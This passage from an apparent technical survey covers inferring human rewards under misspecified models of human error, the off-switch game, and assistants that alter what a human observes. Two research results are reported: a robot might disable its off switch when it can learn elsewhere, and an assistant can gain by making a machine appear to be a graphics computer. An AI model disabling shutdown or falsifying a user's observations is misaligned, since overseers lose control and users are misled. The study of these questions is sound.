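In a richer task, the error rate that the robot expects also affects how much the human can tell it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in their map experiment, where a simulated human steers a route and the robot later collects reward by itself. The reward of each square is a weighted sum of its features, and θ is the list of weights. In the robot's inference method, λ sets how optimal the robot expects the human to be. At λ = 0 it treats her route as random, and at λ = ∞ as perfect.

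The human chose her route τ to teach this robot, by maximizing

(reward along τ) − η · ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the sum of the features along her route, φ_θ is the sum the robot would expect on average from someone with her θ, and η sets how much reward she gives up to match φ_θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured regret, which is the reward the robot could have earned if it had known θ minus the reward it earned with the θ it inferred. Regret was lowest at an intermediate λ.

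Both extremes fail because they make different goals look alike. A robot that expects random wandering expects the same behavior for every θ, so it learns nothing from the human's route. If it expects perfection instead, it can't distinguish between the many values of θ that share the same best route. The office worker example shows why some noise helps. If she is flawless and ignores the robot, she makes two staples at both θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.4. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she makes two staples 61% of the time at θ = 0.1 but only 40% of the time at θ = 0.4, where the wrong choice loses her less reward. Her average output then shows both that she prefers staples and how strongly.

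The simulated human in this experiment made her detours on purpose, so the best λ doesn't measure how often she made mistakes. It let her teach through those detours, because a robot that expects some imperfection can learn from a route that isn't ideal for any θ. This helps only if the human knows how to teach this way. With people who don't teach, a λ that is too low mainly makes the robot underweight good evidence, much as the kitchen robot that expected a noisy literal human underweighted good hints.

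### From a wrong human model to a wrong reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much an error in the human model affects the inferred θ. Their robot watches demonstrations and picks the θ under which the observed actions are most probable according to its model. They measured the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one.

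Their first theorem shows that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred θ. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible human whose most likely actions are exactly those demonstrations and whose action probabilities are arbitrarily close to the model's in every state and for every θ, but for whom the inferred θ is wrong by about half the width of θ's range.

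In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a higher θ makes higher numbers more valuable. She is exactly Boltzmann-rational unless θ is almost 0, in which case she vastly overrates a tiny interval around one particular number. If that number is 1, the robot sees her choose 1 and concludes that θ is close to 1 when it is actually almost 0. The interval can be so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly differs from the Boltzmann model. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because her bias would have to affect precisely the actions the robot sees and not the neighbouring ones.

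Their second theorem rules out such people with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. For every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability, as a function of θ, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. An action that has become less attractive as θ rises can then never become attractive again. If both the real human and the model satisfy this,

E‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(real ‖ assumed)],

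where the right-hand side averages the divergence over the states she visits. The error in the reward is then at most proportional to the error in the model.

The condition can fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The condition also fails in any state where the human's behaviour doesn't depend on θ, as on the map without lava, because a constant function has no curvature.

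The theorem also gives only a weak bound on the size of the error. Hong and colleagues apply it to people with false beliefs about how the world works, such as those who overestimate their control over random events. The divergence is then at most 2|A|R_max / (1 − γ)² times the largest error in the person's transition probabilities, where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. For the grid in their first experiment, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, that factor is 75,000, which is far too large for the bound to be useful.

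The experiments were more reassuring, because the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the human model. In the grid, a person could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer, less valuable place, and 30% of moves went astray. Someone who underestimates this risk heads for the goal too often, and a robot that assumes she judges the risk correctly will overestimate how much the goal is worth to her.

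Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot had to infer the pad's location. Hong and colleagues trained an imitation of the players on the pooled recordings and used it in place of a real human. They then gave the robot a mixture of this imitation and a near-optimal player as its model of the human. The robot inferred the location more accurately as the imitation's share of the mixture rose.

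"On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models" concludes that better human models lead to better inferences, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the inference error, so a more accurate model lowers the bound without necessarily lowering the error. In the Lunar Lander test, the human model was adjusted directly towards the true one, whereas a designer who doesn't know the truth may correct the faults that matter least. In Milli and Dragan's example with nine observations, the model that predicted actions better was worse at inferring goals.

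Finding out what kind of errors people make seems worthwhile. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a robot given the correct model of its simulated human's irrationality with one that always assumed Boltzmann errors. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality itself, and some kinds of irrationality even made the reward easier to infer.

### Which departures do no harm

A stricter test is whether a robot with the wrong model would still reach the right conclusions if it had unlimited data. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows exactly when this happens for three standard models of the human. One of them, maximum causal entropy, describes a person who balances reward against keeping her actions random. The paper uses two standards of success: the weaker requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward,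 and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Robot's model of the human | Departures that preserve the best policies | Departures that preserve the ranking of all policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always optimal | None | None; even a correct model doesn't reveal the ranking |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any behaviour in which she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A different β |
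| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A different weight on randomness |

A wrong β does no harm here because doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, so the robot gets the scale of her preferences wrong but still gets their order right. The error rate does matter in the block game, where it decides whether the robot should answer "side" or "top", because the robot has much less evidence. With unlimited data the prior no longer matters, but a robot that has seen only one block must weigh it against the prior, and the weight depends on how often she makes mistakes.

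None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about how actions change the world. Many reward functions produce the same behaviour at a given discount factor. Which of them the robot infers doesn't matter at that factor, because they share the same best policies, but it does matter at a different factor, where their best policies can differ. This result requires exact agreement, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies. However, their later analysis of approximate errors, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

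Skalse and Abate disagree with Hong and colleagues largely because they make different assumptions about θ. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine θ uniquely and that behaviour changes with θ in a regular way. Skalse and Abate mostly allow any reward for any transition, so very different rewards can explain almost the same behaviour. A designer who can describe what people want with a few well-understood numbers, such as the location of a landing pad, has some reason to hope that errors in the inferred reward will grow only gradually with errors in the human model. There is much less reason to hope for this when the goals are open-ended.

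### Mistakes that repeat

According to the table's most permissive entry, a Boltzmann model can still work despite many kinds of error, as long as the person takes the best action most often. A person with a bad habit breaks this condition. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who could walk to work by route A, B or C. B is the shortest, but she has taken A four days in a row. Given that her only goal is to get to work, a Boltzmann model still predicts B for the fifth day, because it treats each choice as a random draw that depends only on the current state, not on her earlier choices.

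When the goal is unknown, a robot that assumes independent errors can become too confident about it. Suppose the human in the block game wants the same shape in several rounds, with b = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, and starts at the side every time. If her errors are independent, the robot's belief in A should rise from 0.31 after one round to 0.64 after two and 0.88 after three. Now suppose that one person in five has learned the code backwards and always uses it that way. The average error rate is the same, but the second and third blocks add no information, so the robot's belief should stay at 0.31. A robot that assumes independent errors will be 88% sure of A after three rounds, even though A is still the less likely goal.

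Laidlaw and Dragan let the errors persist by applying the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of to actions or sequences of actions. The *Boltzmann policy distribution* supposes that the person has settled on one policy π, with

p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π)),

where J(π) is the reward that the policy earns on average. Every observed action then changes the probabilities of the policies by Bayes' rule, and the robot predicts her next action by averaging over the policies that remain plausible.

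The formula also needs a starting distribution over policies, which determines how consistent people are assumed to be. With three equally good routes and the setting Laidlaw and Dragan used in their main experiments, observing someone take route A for four days raises the predicted probability of A from 33% to 91%. If route B is better, the probability is lower, but each further day on A still raises it.

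There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the state and a random vector and returns action probabilities. Each vector stands for one policy. The training favors policies that get high reward but keeps them varied. They trained a second network on thousands of simulated games to predict the person's next action from everything the person has done so far.

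They tested this on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people playing the cooking game *Overcooked*. In three kitchens, a Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than chance. With no earlier human recordings and less than three minutes of observing each player, the new model predicted almost as well as an imitation model trained on many recordings. An agent trained with policies drawn from the distribution also worked better with a simulated human than an agent trained with a Boltzmann partner did.

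Surprisingly, giving this agent a memory of its partner's earlier moves made little difference. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with a memory are harder to train. The agent may also have gained more from practising with a variety of consistent partners than from working out which kind of partner it had.

The goal in these tests was known. If the robot also has to infer θ, it could explain four days on route A as a habit or as a liking for A that has nothing to do with its length. Watching her walk to work again can't show which explanation is right, but watching her choose a route somewhere else might, if the liking carries over and the habit doesn't. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference but left testing this to future work. They also note that the model may fail for people who are far from optimal, because it still gives good policies most of the probability.

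*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes a smaller change by letting β vary with the state. This can describe someone who is careful at a busy crossing and careless on an empty road. But as long as β stays positive, the best action is the most likely one, so the model can't describe the person who prefers the shortest route but takes A every day by mistake. Skalse and Abate's result implies that, given enough data, a robot that wrongly assumed a constant β would still find the best policies for Lerner's human. Repeated mistakes like taking A are more dangerous than random ones, because more data makes the robot more confident in the wrong goal.

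### Letting a fallible human decide

The human's errors also affect whether the robot should let her overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action worth U to the human, where she knows U but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

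If the human never errs, she stops the robot exactly when U is negative. The robot's expected payoff from waiting is then the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as much as it would get from acting or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Now let her err. Suppose U is 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and she makes the wrong decision with probability ε in either case. Waiting earns p(1 − ε) − (1 − p)ε, which simplifies to p − ε. Acting earns 2p − 1 and switching off earns 0. Waiting is therefore best when

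ε < min(p, 1 − p).

As in the block game, the robot defers only if the human's error rate is lower than the probability that the robot's best guess is wrong. A robot that is 99% sure of its guess defers only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time, and a robot that is completely sure never defers to anyone who errs at all.

High stakes make the robot more willing to wait for the human's decision. If a good action gains 1 and a bad one loses 10, a robot that is 90% sure the action is good should wait if the human's error rate is below 47%.

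Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the robot go ahead. For a normal distribution, the average of U · π(U) equals μ · E[π(U)] + σ² · E[π′(U)], where π′ is the slope of π. Subtracting what the robot could get by itself, which is μ if μ is positive and 0 if not, gives the advantage of waiting:

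Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(she overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is what the robot gains because her decision depends on U, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. If she is equally likely to press the switch whatever U is, the slope is zero and waiting can't be better. The robot may still defer to her when its solver treats her as a fixed part of the environment, but only if her policy responds to what she wants. If she tends to approve bad actions and stop good ones, the average slope is negative and the robot should never wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

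For a Boltzmann-rational human, the slope is β · π(U)(1 − π(U)), so she errs mostly when U is close to zero and little is at stake. A similar human who judges U with normally distributed noise gives simple numbers. If the robot expects the action to be worth 1, it should wait only if its own uncertainty is large enough:

| Standard deviation of her noise | Standard deviation of the robot's belief above which it should wait |
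| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 1.54 |

The robot can therefore be the better judge on average and still gain by waiting for the human's decision. When her noise is 2 and the robot's own standard deviation is 1.6, it gains because she has information that it lacks.

In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot earned most when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it less certain than the evidence warranted led it to defer more often but made it less useful, especially when it had many possible actions. They also warn that the switch is the robot's only source of information in this game. If the robot could learn about U in another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

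Overestimating the human's error rate loses little expected reward if p, the robot's probability that its action is good, is accurate, but the loss can be much larger if p is wrong. Suppose p = 0.95 and the human errs 2% of the time. A robot that thinks she errs 10% of the time acts without asking, which earns 0.9 instead of 0.93 if p is accurate. If such actions are in fact good only half the time, acting earns 0 and waiting would have earned 0.48. The off switch is most valuable when the robot's beliefs are wrong, but the robot uses those same beliefs to decide whether to leave it working.

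### Noise that comes from forced choices

The original game doesn't specify where the robot's belief about U comes from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a first stage in which the human communicates her preferences and the robot learns her utilities from them. It finds that if she is prone to error, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about those utilities. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) develop this further by having the human compare pairs of options, with random noise in each judgement. The robot uses these comparisons to infer a probability distribution over her utility function.

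In 1,000 simulations with thirty noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's utilities never deferred to her. Three robots that kept some measure of uncertainty sometimes deferred, and how accurately they calculated that uncertainty made little difference. The robot with only a best estimate acts as if it were certain, even though thirty noisy comparisons leave plenty of doubt. If asking the human carries any penalty, this robot doesn't defer even to a human who never errs.

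Benavoli and colleagues also show that a person can look noisy without making any mistakes. Suppose she judges options by two standards, such as price and safety, and has no fixed rate of exchange between them. Her preferences are then *incomplete*: when one option is cheaper and the other safer, she may prefer neither. If she has to choose anyway, she may weigh price heavily on one occasion and safety on the next. To a robot that assumes a single utility function, her choices look like those of someone with noise proportional to

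|d₁ − d₂|,

where d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the two options by each standard. If an option is better by 3 on both, the noise is zero. If it is better by 3 on one and worse by 3 on the other, the noise is proportional to 6.

A robot that treats this noise as error will wrongly infer that she is least reliable on the questions where her values conflict, and will be most inclined to overrule her there. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the usual preference data for training language models has this flaw, because annotators have to pick one of two answers even when they find them incomparable.

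Their remedy is to let the human say that she can't compare two options, and to have the robot learn several utility functions at once. They prove that if she applies her standards without error, no other choice is then better than deferring to her, whether or not the robot is uncertain. This guarantee is limited because an option counts as "better" only if it wins by her standards taken together. Acting and deferring can therefore be incomparable too, which leaves the robot no reason to pick either.

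Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose a rule for shutdown commands that doesn't depend on such comparisons. The robot ranks obeying a shutdown command above every other consideration. They assume that the human's noise affects her judgements about the task but never the command itself, which they consider simple enough for a fallible person to get right. That is plausible for most adults, but the toddler in the car could give the command by mistake, and the robot would still obey it.

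## When the human looks only at immediate results

A person who never chooses an action by mistake can still reduce the reward she and the robot earn together if she considers only her action's immediate reward. The office worker with θ = 0.49, mentioned earlier, is an example. In that game from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, she makes two items, and the robot then makes ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Paperclips are worth θ, staples are worth 1 − θ, and every θ is equally likely.

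A *greedy* human maximises the reward of her own two items. She makes two staples if θ is below one half, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly one half. A robot that knows this and sees two staples believes that θ is uniform between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4. It expects a reward of 67.5 from ninety staples and 50 from fifty of each item, so it makes ninety staples. By the same reasoning, it makes ninety paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is one half and makes fifty of each, because they are worth 50 and ninety of either kind are worth 45.

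A far-sighted human who knows these replies compares the totals:

| She makes | The robot makes | Value of her own items | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two staples | Ninety staples | 2(1 − θ) | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | Fifty of each | 1 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | Ninety paperclips | 2θ | 92θ |

The first total falls to 51 at θ = 41/92 (about 0.446), and the last rises to 51 at θ = 51/92 (about 0.554). Between these values, she does best to make one of each. At θ = 0.49, which is in this interval, a greedy choice earns the pair 46.92 instead of 51.

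Outside the interval greed loses nothing. Inside it, the loss rises in a straight line from zero at either edge to 51 − 46 = 5 in the middle. The average loss is therefore the area of a triangle:

½ · (10/92) · 5 = 25/92 ≈ 0.27.

The greedy human and her robot earn 69 on average, 0.4% less than the optimal pair's 69.27. But a human with θ very close to one half loses almost a tenth of her reward.

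None of this is misspecification loss, because correcting the robot's model of the human would not change what the robot does. Suppose the robot expects a far-sighted human and meets a greedy one. After she makes two staples, it believes that θ is uniform between 0 and 41/92, with a mean of 0.22, when the correct mean is 0.25. But the mixed batch beats ninety staples only if the mean is above 4/9, so the robot makes ninety staples either way. The same holds if she makes two paperclips.

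But she could gain the 0.27 by changing only her own behaviour. The literal human in the block game, by contrast, can already be doing as well as anyone could with her robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the office game to prove that expert behaviour need not be a best response to a robot that expects it. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to stop behaving like experts and start teaching the robot.

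The opposite mismatch, where a far-sighted human works with a robot built for a greedy one, is also risky. A greedy human makes one of each with probability zero, so a robot built for her loses nothing by planning a bad reply to it, such as ninety staples. If a far-sighted human then made one of each throughout the interval, the pair would lose 5 on average in 10/92 of all games, or 0.54 overall, which is twice the loss from greed.

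### When a wrong belief changes the robot's choice

In a game where the robot replies once to an action a of the human's, the misspecification loss is

Σ_a P(a) · [value of the best reply to a − value of the robot's reply to a],

where P(a) is how often she really takes the action, and both values use the belief that her real behaviour justifies. The loss is zero exactly when, after every action she actually takes, the reply the robot picks is also a best reply under the justified belief. The two beliefs may be far apart, as long as no boundary between one best reply and another lies between them. In a longer game it is enough that this holds at each of the robot's decisions.

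In the office, the robot's choice changes at a mean of 4/9. The means of 0.22 and 0.25 are both well below that, so the robot makes the same choice with either. In Lazarski and Fisac's block game, the choice changes at a belief of one half in goal A. When the prior for goal A is 0.2 and the human is literal, a block at the side makes the pragmatic robot certain of goal A, although the justified belief is only 1/3. These two beliefs are on opposite sides of one half, so the misreading reverses the robot's choice.

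The robot's mistaken assumption that the human is far-sighted is harmless in the office game only because of the numbers chosen. If the robot's mixed batch contained 68 of each item instead of 50, the assumption would reduce the reward. After a greedy human makes two staples, ninety staples are worth 67.5 on average and the mixed batch is worth 68, so the robot should make the mixed batch. But a far-sighted human would make two staples only if θ were below 1/4, so a robot that expects a far-sighted human makes ninety staples. With the greedy human it earns 69 on average, compared with 69.5 for a robot that models her correctly and 74.75 for the optimal pair. Of the 5.75 shortfall, 0.5 is misspecification loss, and the other 5.25 would remain even if the robot modeled her correctly.

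### Expert and instructive demonstrations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the benefit of teaching in their map experiment, where the robot takes over the steering halfway through. The robot's inference method assumes that the human chooses a good route for its own sake. The expert does this, planning several moves ahead but ignoring everything after the robot takes over. The instructive human makes detours to teach the robot.

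The reward depended on either three or ten features of the map. For each number of features, the experiment tested both kinds of human on the same 500 randomly drawn reward parameters. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Features | Demonstration | Robot's regret | Divergence between predicted and true routes | Squared error in the inferred reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
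| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

The robot did far better with the instructive human than with the expert, even though its model of the expert was roughly right and its model of the instructive human was wrong. Evidently, a human who understands how the robot makes inferences can compensate for its wrong model of her.

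Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the gap as especially large with ten features, but their numbers hardly support this. Regret falls by 11.8 with ten features and by 11.1 with three, and the other two measures improve more with three. With ten features, the inferred reward is almost as wrong after an instructive demonstration as after an expert one, yet regret falls by nearly three quarters, so most of the remaining error made little difference to the robot's choices.

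The regret covers only the robot's half of the task, so the table leaves out whatever reward the instructive human gave up by taking a detour. She also knew exactly how the robot would interpret her route, and few real users would know that.

### An assistant that changes what she sees

In all these games the human sees everything the robot sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) lets each player see only part of the world, and lets the assistant's actions affect what the human observes. An action *interferes with observations* if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but would give the human strictly more information. A human *acts naively* if she picks the action with the most immediate reward whenever her choice can't affect the state of the world. Like the greedy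 office worker, she won't give up immediate reward to inform the assistant.

In the main example, a human picks one of two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about which company made the processor. The assistant sees her choice and later schedules another job for her, where it must pick the type of computer.

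Suppose choosing the right type of machine for the later job is worth 1, choosing the right brand for the present job is worth 0.1, and all preferences are equally likely. Both machines available today are the ordinary type. If the assistant shows her this, she picks her favourite brand and earns 0.1. The assistant learns nothing about which type she prefers, so it guesses for the later job and earns 0.5 on average. If the assistant makes one machine look like a graphics machine, she chooses by type. She gets her favourite brand half the time, which is worth 0.05 on average, but the assistant learns which type to choose for the later job and earns 1. The total rises from 0.6 to 1.05.

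The general result is that a game exists in which a human who acts naively can be part of an optimal pair, but only if the assistant interferes with her observations. This remains true if the assistant knows nothing that she doesn't, and also if it can send her messages. The result doesn't show that every short-sighted user gives an assistant a reason to interfere, or how common such games are.

Emmons and colleagues prove that the incentive disappears in two cases:

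- If the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair involves no interference, provided that the human plays her part in it. In the example, she could pick the left machine to mean "graphics" and the right one to mean "ordinary", whatever their brands. This also earns 1.05, but Emmons and colleagues find it implausible that people would follow such a code against their own preferences.
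- If both can send each other messages, there is an optimal pair in which she acts naively and the assistant never interferes. A message doesn't reduce her immediate reward, so even a naive human is willing to send a true one. In the example they would earn 1.1.

The second theorem assumes that messages take no effort and that both sides understand them. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this always holds in practice, and note that an assistant that makes many decisions would become tiresome if it asked about each one.

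The paper avoids the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. If she knows that some displays are false, she takes that into account, and she may still choose by type because other displays are true. A person who doesn't know the policy would be wrong about which machines were on offer.

An assistant can have reasons to interfere even with a human who isn't short-sighted. It may hide software versions it knows are incompatible so that she installs one that works, though it wouldn't need to if it could tell her directly. It may also withhold detail from a Boltzmann-rational human. Suppose she must pick one of two settings, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 more than the other, with equal probability. She can learn which is better and by how much from a full manual, but only which is better from a summary. With β = 1, she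 earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. She does worse with the manual because a Boltzmann-rational human makes many mistakes when she knows that little is at stake. Whether real people would do better with the summary depends on whether their errors follow that pattern.

### Short horizons and changing plans

Greed is the extreme case of two different departures from full planning. A person with a short horizon doesn't look far enough ahead, while a *time-inconsistent* person makes plans and later prefers to abandon them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes both by the weight d(t) that a person gives to reward t steps away. A person with a short horizon gives full weight to the next few steps and none to the rest. *Hyperbolic* discounting uses d(t) = 1/(1 + kt),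 which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Only exponential discounting, with d(t) = γᵗ, never reverses a preference as time passes, and this includes pure greed, where γ = 0.

In one example, a person decides whether to join a gym and exercise. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, and the benefits, which come one step later, are worth 30. At either of the first two steps, she can go home instead, which is worth 0.

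| Weight on later rewards | Buying and exercising, seen from the start | Exercising, once she has a membership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (greedy) | −1 | −16 |
| Full weight on the present and next step only | −17 | 14 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Full weight on everything | 13 | 14 |

The two middle rows show reversals in opposite directions. The planner with the two-step window rejects the gym because she can't yet see the benefits, though she would gladly exercise if she already had a membership. The hyperbolic discounter likes the plan at the start and dislikes it when the time comes. If she is *naive* about this, she buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* discounter foresees that she wouldn't exercise, so she goes home at once.

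An assistant that sees someone go home at the start therefore can't tell how to help her. Buying her a membership would help the planner with the short window but not the greedy human or the sophisticated hyperbolic one. A time-inconsistent person may need fewer options instead. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) studies a principal who removes distracting tasks, or adds helpful shortcuts, so that a person like this reaches a goal she would otherwise give up on.

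Whether this counts as help depends on which of her preferences the assistant serves, because she thinks exercising is worthwhile at the start but not at the gym door. An assistance game is defined with a single discounted sum of reward for judging both players. When the human is time-inconsistent, the designer has to decide which of her views that sum represents before an optimal pair or misspecification loss is well defined.

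*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) fits a model in which a person's planning horizon changes with the situation. The data are recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The model learns one reward function and several policies. Each policy adds up reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything later. Another component sets each policy's weight based on the current state.

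On episodes held out from training, the model's most probable action matched the person's 64.7% of the time in the crossing task, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes full planning. On the highway, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Limited foresight may not explain the whole gain, because a mixture of policies is more flexible than a single one. But the inferred horizons correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that the horizons capture something about the person.

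A short horizon can make it easier to infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* simulated drivers who plan three, five or seven steps ahead while merging into traffic, each with one of four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their preferences, so a robot with the correct model of them learned almost nothing about what they wanted. When drivers planned three steps ahead, some of those who cared most about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road, and the robot typically gave the true preferences a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for a uniform guess.

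However, the robot has to know that the person is short-sighted. In a small grid from the same study, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a better one is beyond that range. A robot that assumes full planning with Boltzmann errors concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. Across the study, robots with this assumption could do worse than if they had ignored the person's behaviour and kept their prior. Assuming a short horizon of the wrong length, or a low discount factor in place of a short horizon, still worked better than assuming Boltzmann errors.

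When Hong and colleagues lowered the simulated human's discount factor in their grids, the error in the inferred reward again grew only gradually. However, their robot had to infer only one number, the value of the distant goal.

**People who change their minds.** *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models hyperbolic discounters looking for lunch. A naive one sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. A sophisticated one with similar tastes takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The program uses Bayes' rule to jointly infer a person's tastes, how strongly they discount, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are naive or sophisticated. After seeing someone eat at the donut shop twice and take the longer route to the café once, it gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A model without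 time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues checked this against the judgement of fifty people who saw the same three trips, and 54% of them thought she preferred the café. With a reported margin of seven points, that is too close to an even split to establish what most people would infer. The check also compares the program with other people's guesses, because the walker was simulated and had no real preferences to compare it with.

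Even with a correct model of the human and unlimited data, an assistant may not be able to learn what she values. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every task of limited length, a person's behaviour fits several reward functions that call for different plans under exponential discounting, unless her relative weight on the next step equals the planner's γ. In the gym, the greedy human goes home whether the benefits of exercise are worth 30 or 3,000, so an assistant can't learn which by watching her. The office robot avoids this problem only because the θ that determines the value of the human's two items also determines the value of the robot's ninety items.

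## Planning when the kind of human is unknown

An assistant that sees someone go home instead of joining a gym doesn't have to decide at once whether she is greedy, short-sighted or a hyperbolic discounter. It can treat this as one more unknown and let her later actions narrow it down. Write ψ for everything the designer leaves open about how she acts, such as her error rate, her planning horizon or a particular bias. Her policy is now π_H(aᴴ | s, θ, ψ), and the robot keeps a joint belief over goals and kinds of human:

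b′(θ, ψ) ∝ π_H(aᴴ | s, θ, ψ) · b(θ, ψ).

Suppose that in the block game the prior probability of goal A is 0.2 and half of all users are pedagogic. A single move then changes the belief about both unknowns:

| | Before she moves | After "side" | After "top" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants A, literal | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wants A, pedagogic | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wants B, literal | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
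| Wants B, pedagogic | 0.40 | 0 | 0.67 |

Once the human has placed a block at the side, she must want A if she is pedagogic. The robot would lose this link between her goal and her kind if it kept a separate belief about each.

If the same person comes back with a new goal each round, the robot can learn whether she is literal or pedagogic. A literal human starts on top in 40% of rounds and a pedagogic one in 80%, so if she starts on top in eight of the first ten, the robot can be 97% sure that she is pedagogic. With this mix of users, a robot that is always literal and a robot that is always pragmatic both average 1.6 a round, while a robot that has identified the kind of person averages 1.8.

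Treating the kind of human as unknown makes the planning problem larger, with |S|·|Θ|·|Ψ| hidden states instead of |S|·|Θ|. A designer who allows for five error rates, five horizons, and either teaching or not teaching has 50 kinds of human, so six recipes in the kitchen become 300 combinations. QMDP, which solves one planning problem per goal, must now solve one per combination. Each further trait multiplies the total again. The extra planning uses up part of the computation that the solver saved by fixing the human's policy. But she still follows a fixed rule for each θ and ψ, so the solver doesn't have to consider the coordinator's |Aᴴ|^|Θ| decision rules.

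The robot also gains a reason to act in ways that reveal what kind of person it is helping. An assistant can do this by making suggestions, because different people react to them differently. The robot in the block game can't, because the human's habits don't depend on its replies.

### Advice the human can refuse

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) presents an assistant for people facing a problem they have never solved before, such as an architect with a new client. "Zero-shot" means that the assistant has never observed this person at work. In the standard version, the assistant can only suggest an action, and the person takes it or does something else.

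In their model she first thinks of an action a by herself, choosing in the Boltzmann-rational way with precision β₁. She then compares it with the suggestion a′ and switches with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ · [Q(a′) − Q(a)])).

In one experiment β₂ is ten times β₁, because comparing two options is easier than finding one. With β₁ = 2, she accepts a suggestion worth 0.05 more than her own idea 73% of the time. The Q-values are the ones she would calculate herself, so they can be biased if she overlooks options or misjudges what will happen.

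The planner is a tree search similar to POMCP, in which each simulation samples a ψ as well as a θ. Simulated users who dislike a suggestion mostly refuse it, so the average returns on the refusal branch already reflect what a refusal would reveal about the user. The search can therefore favour a suggestion partly for the information in the user's answer.

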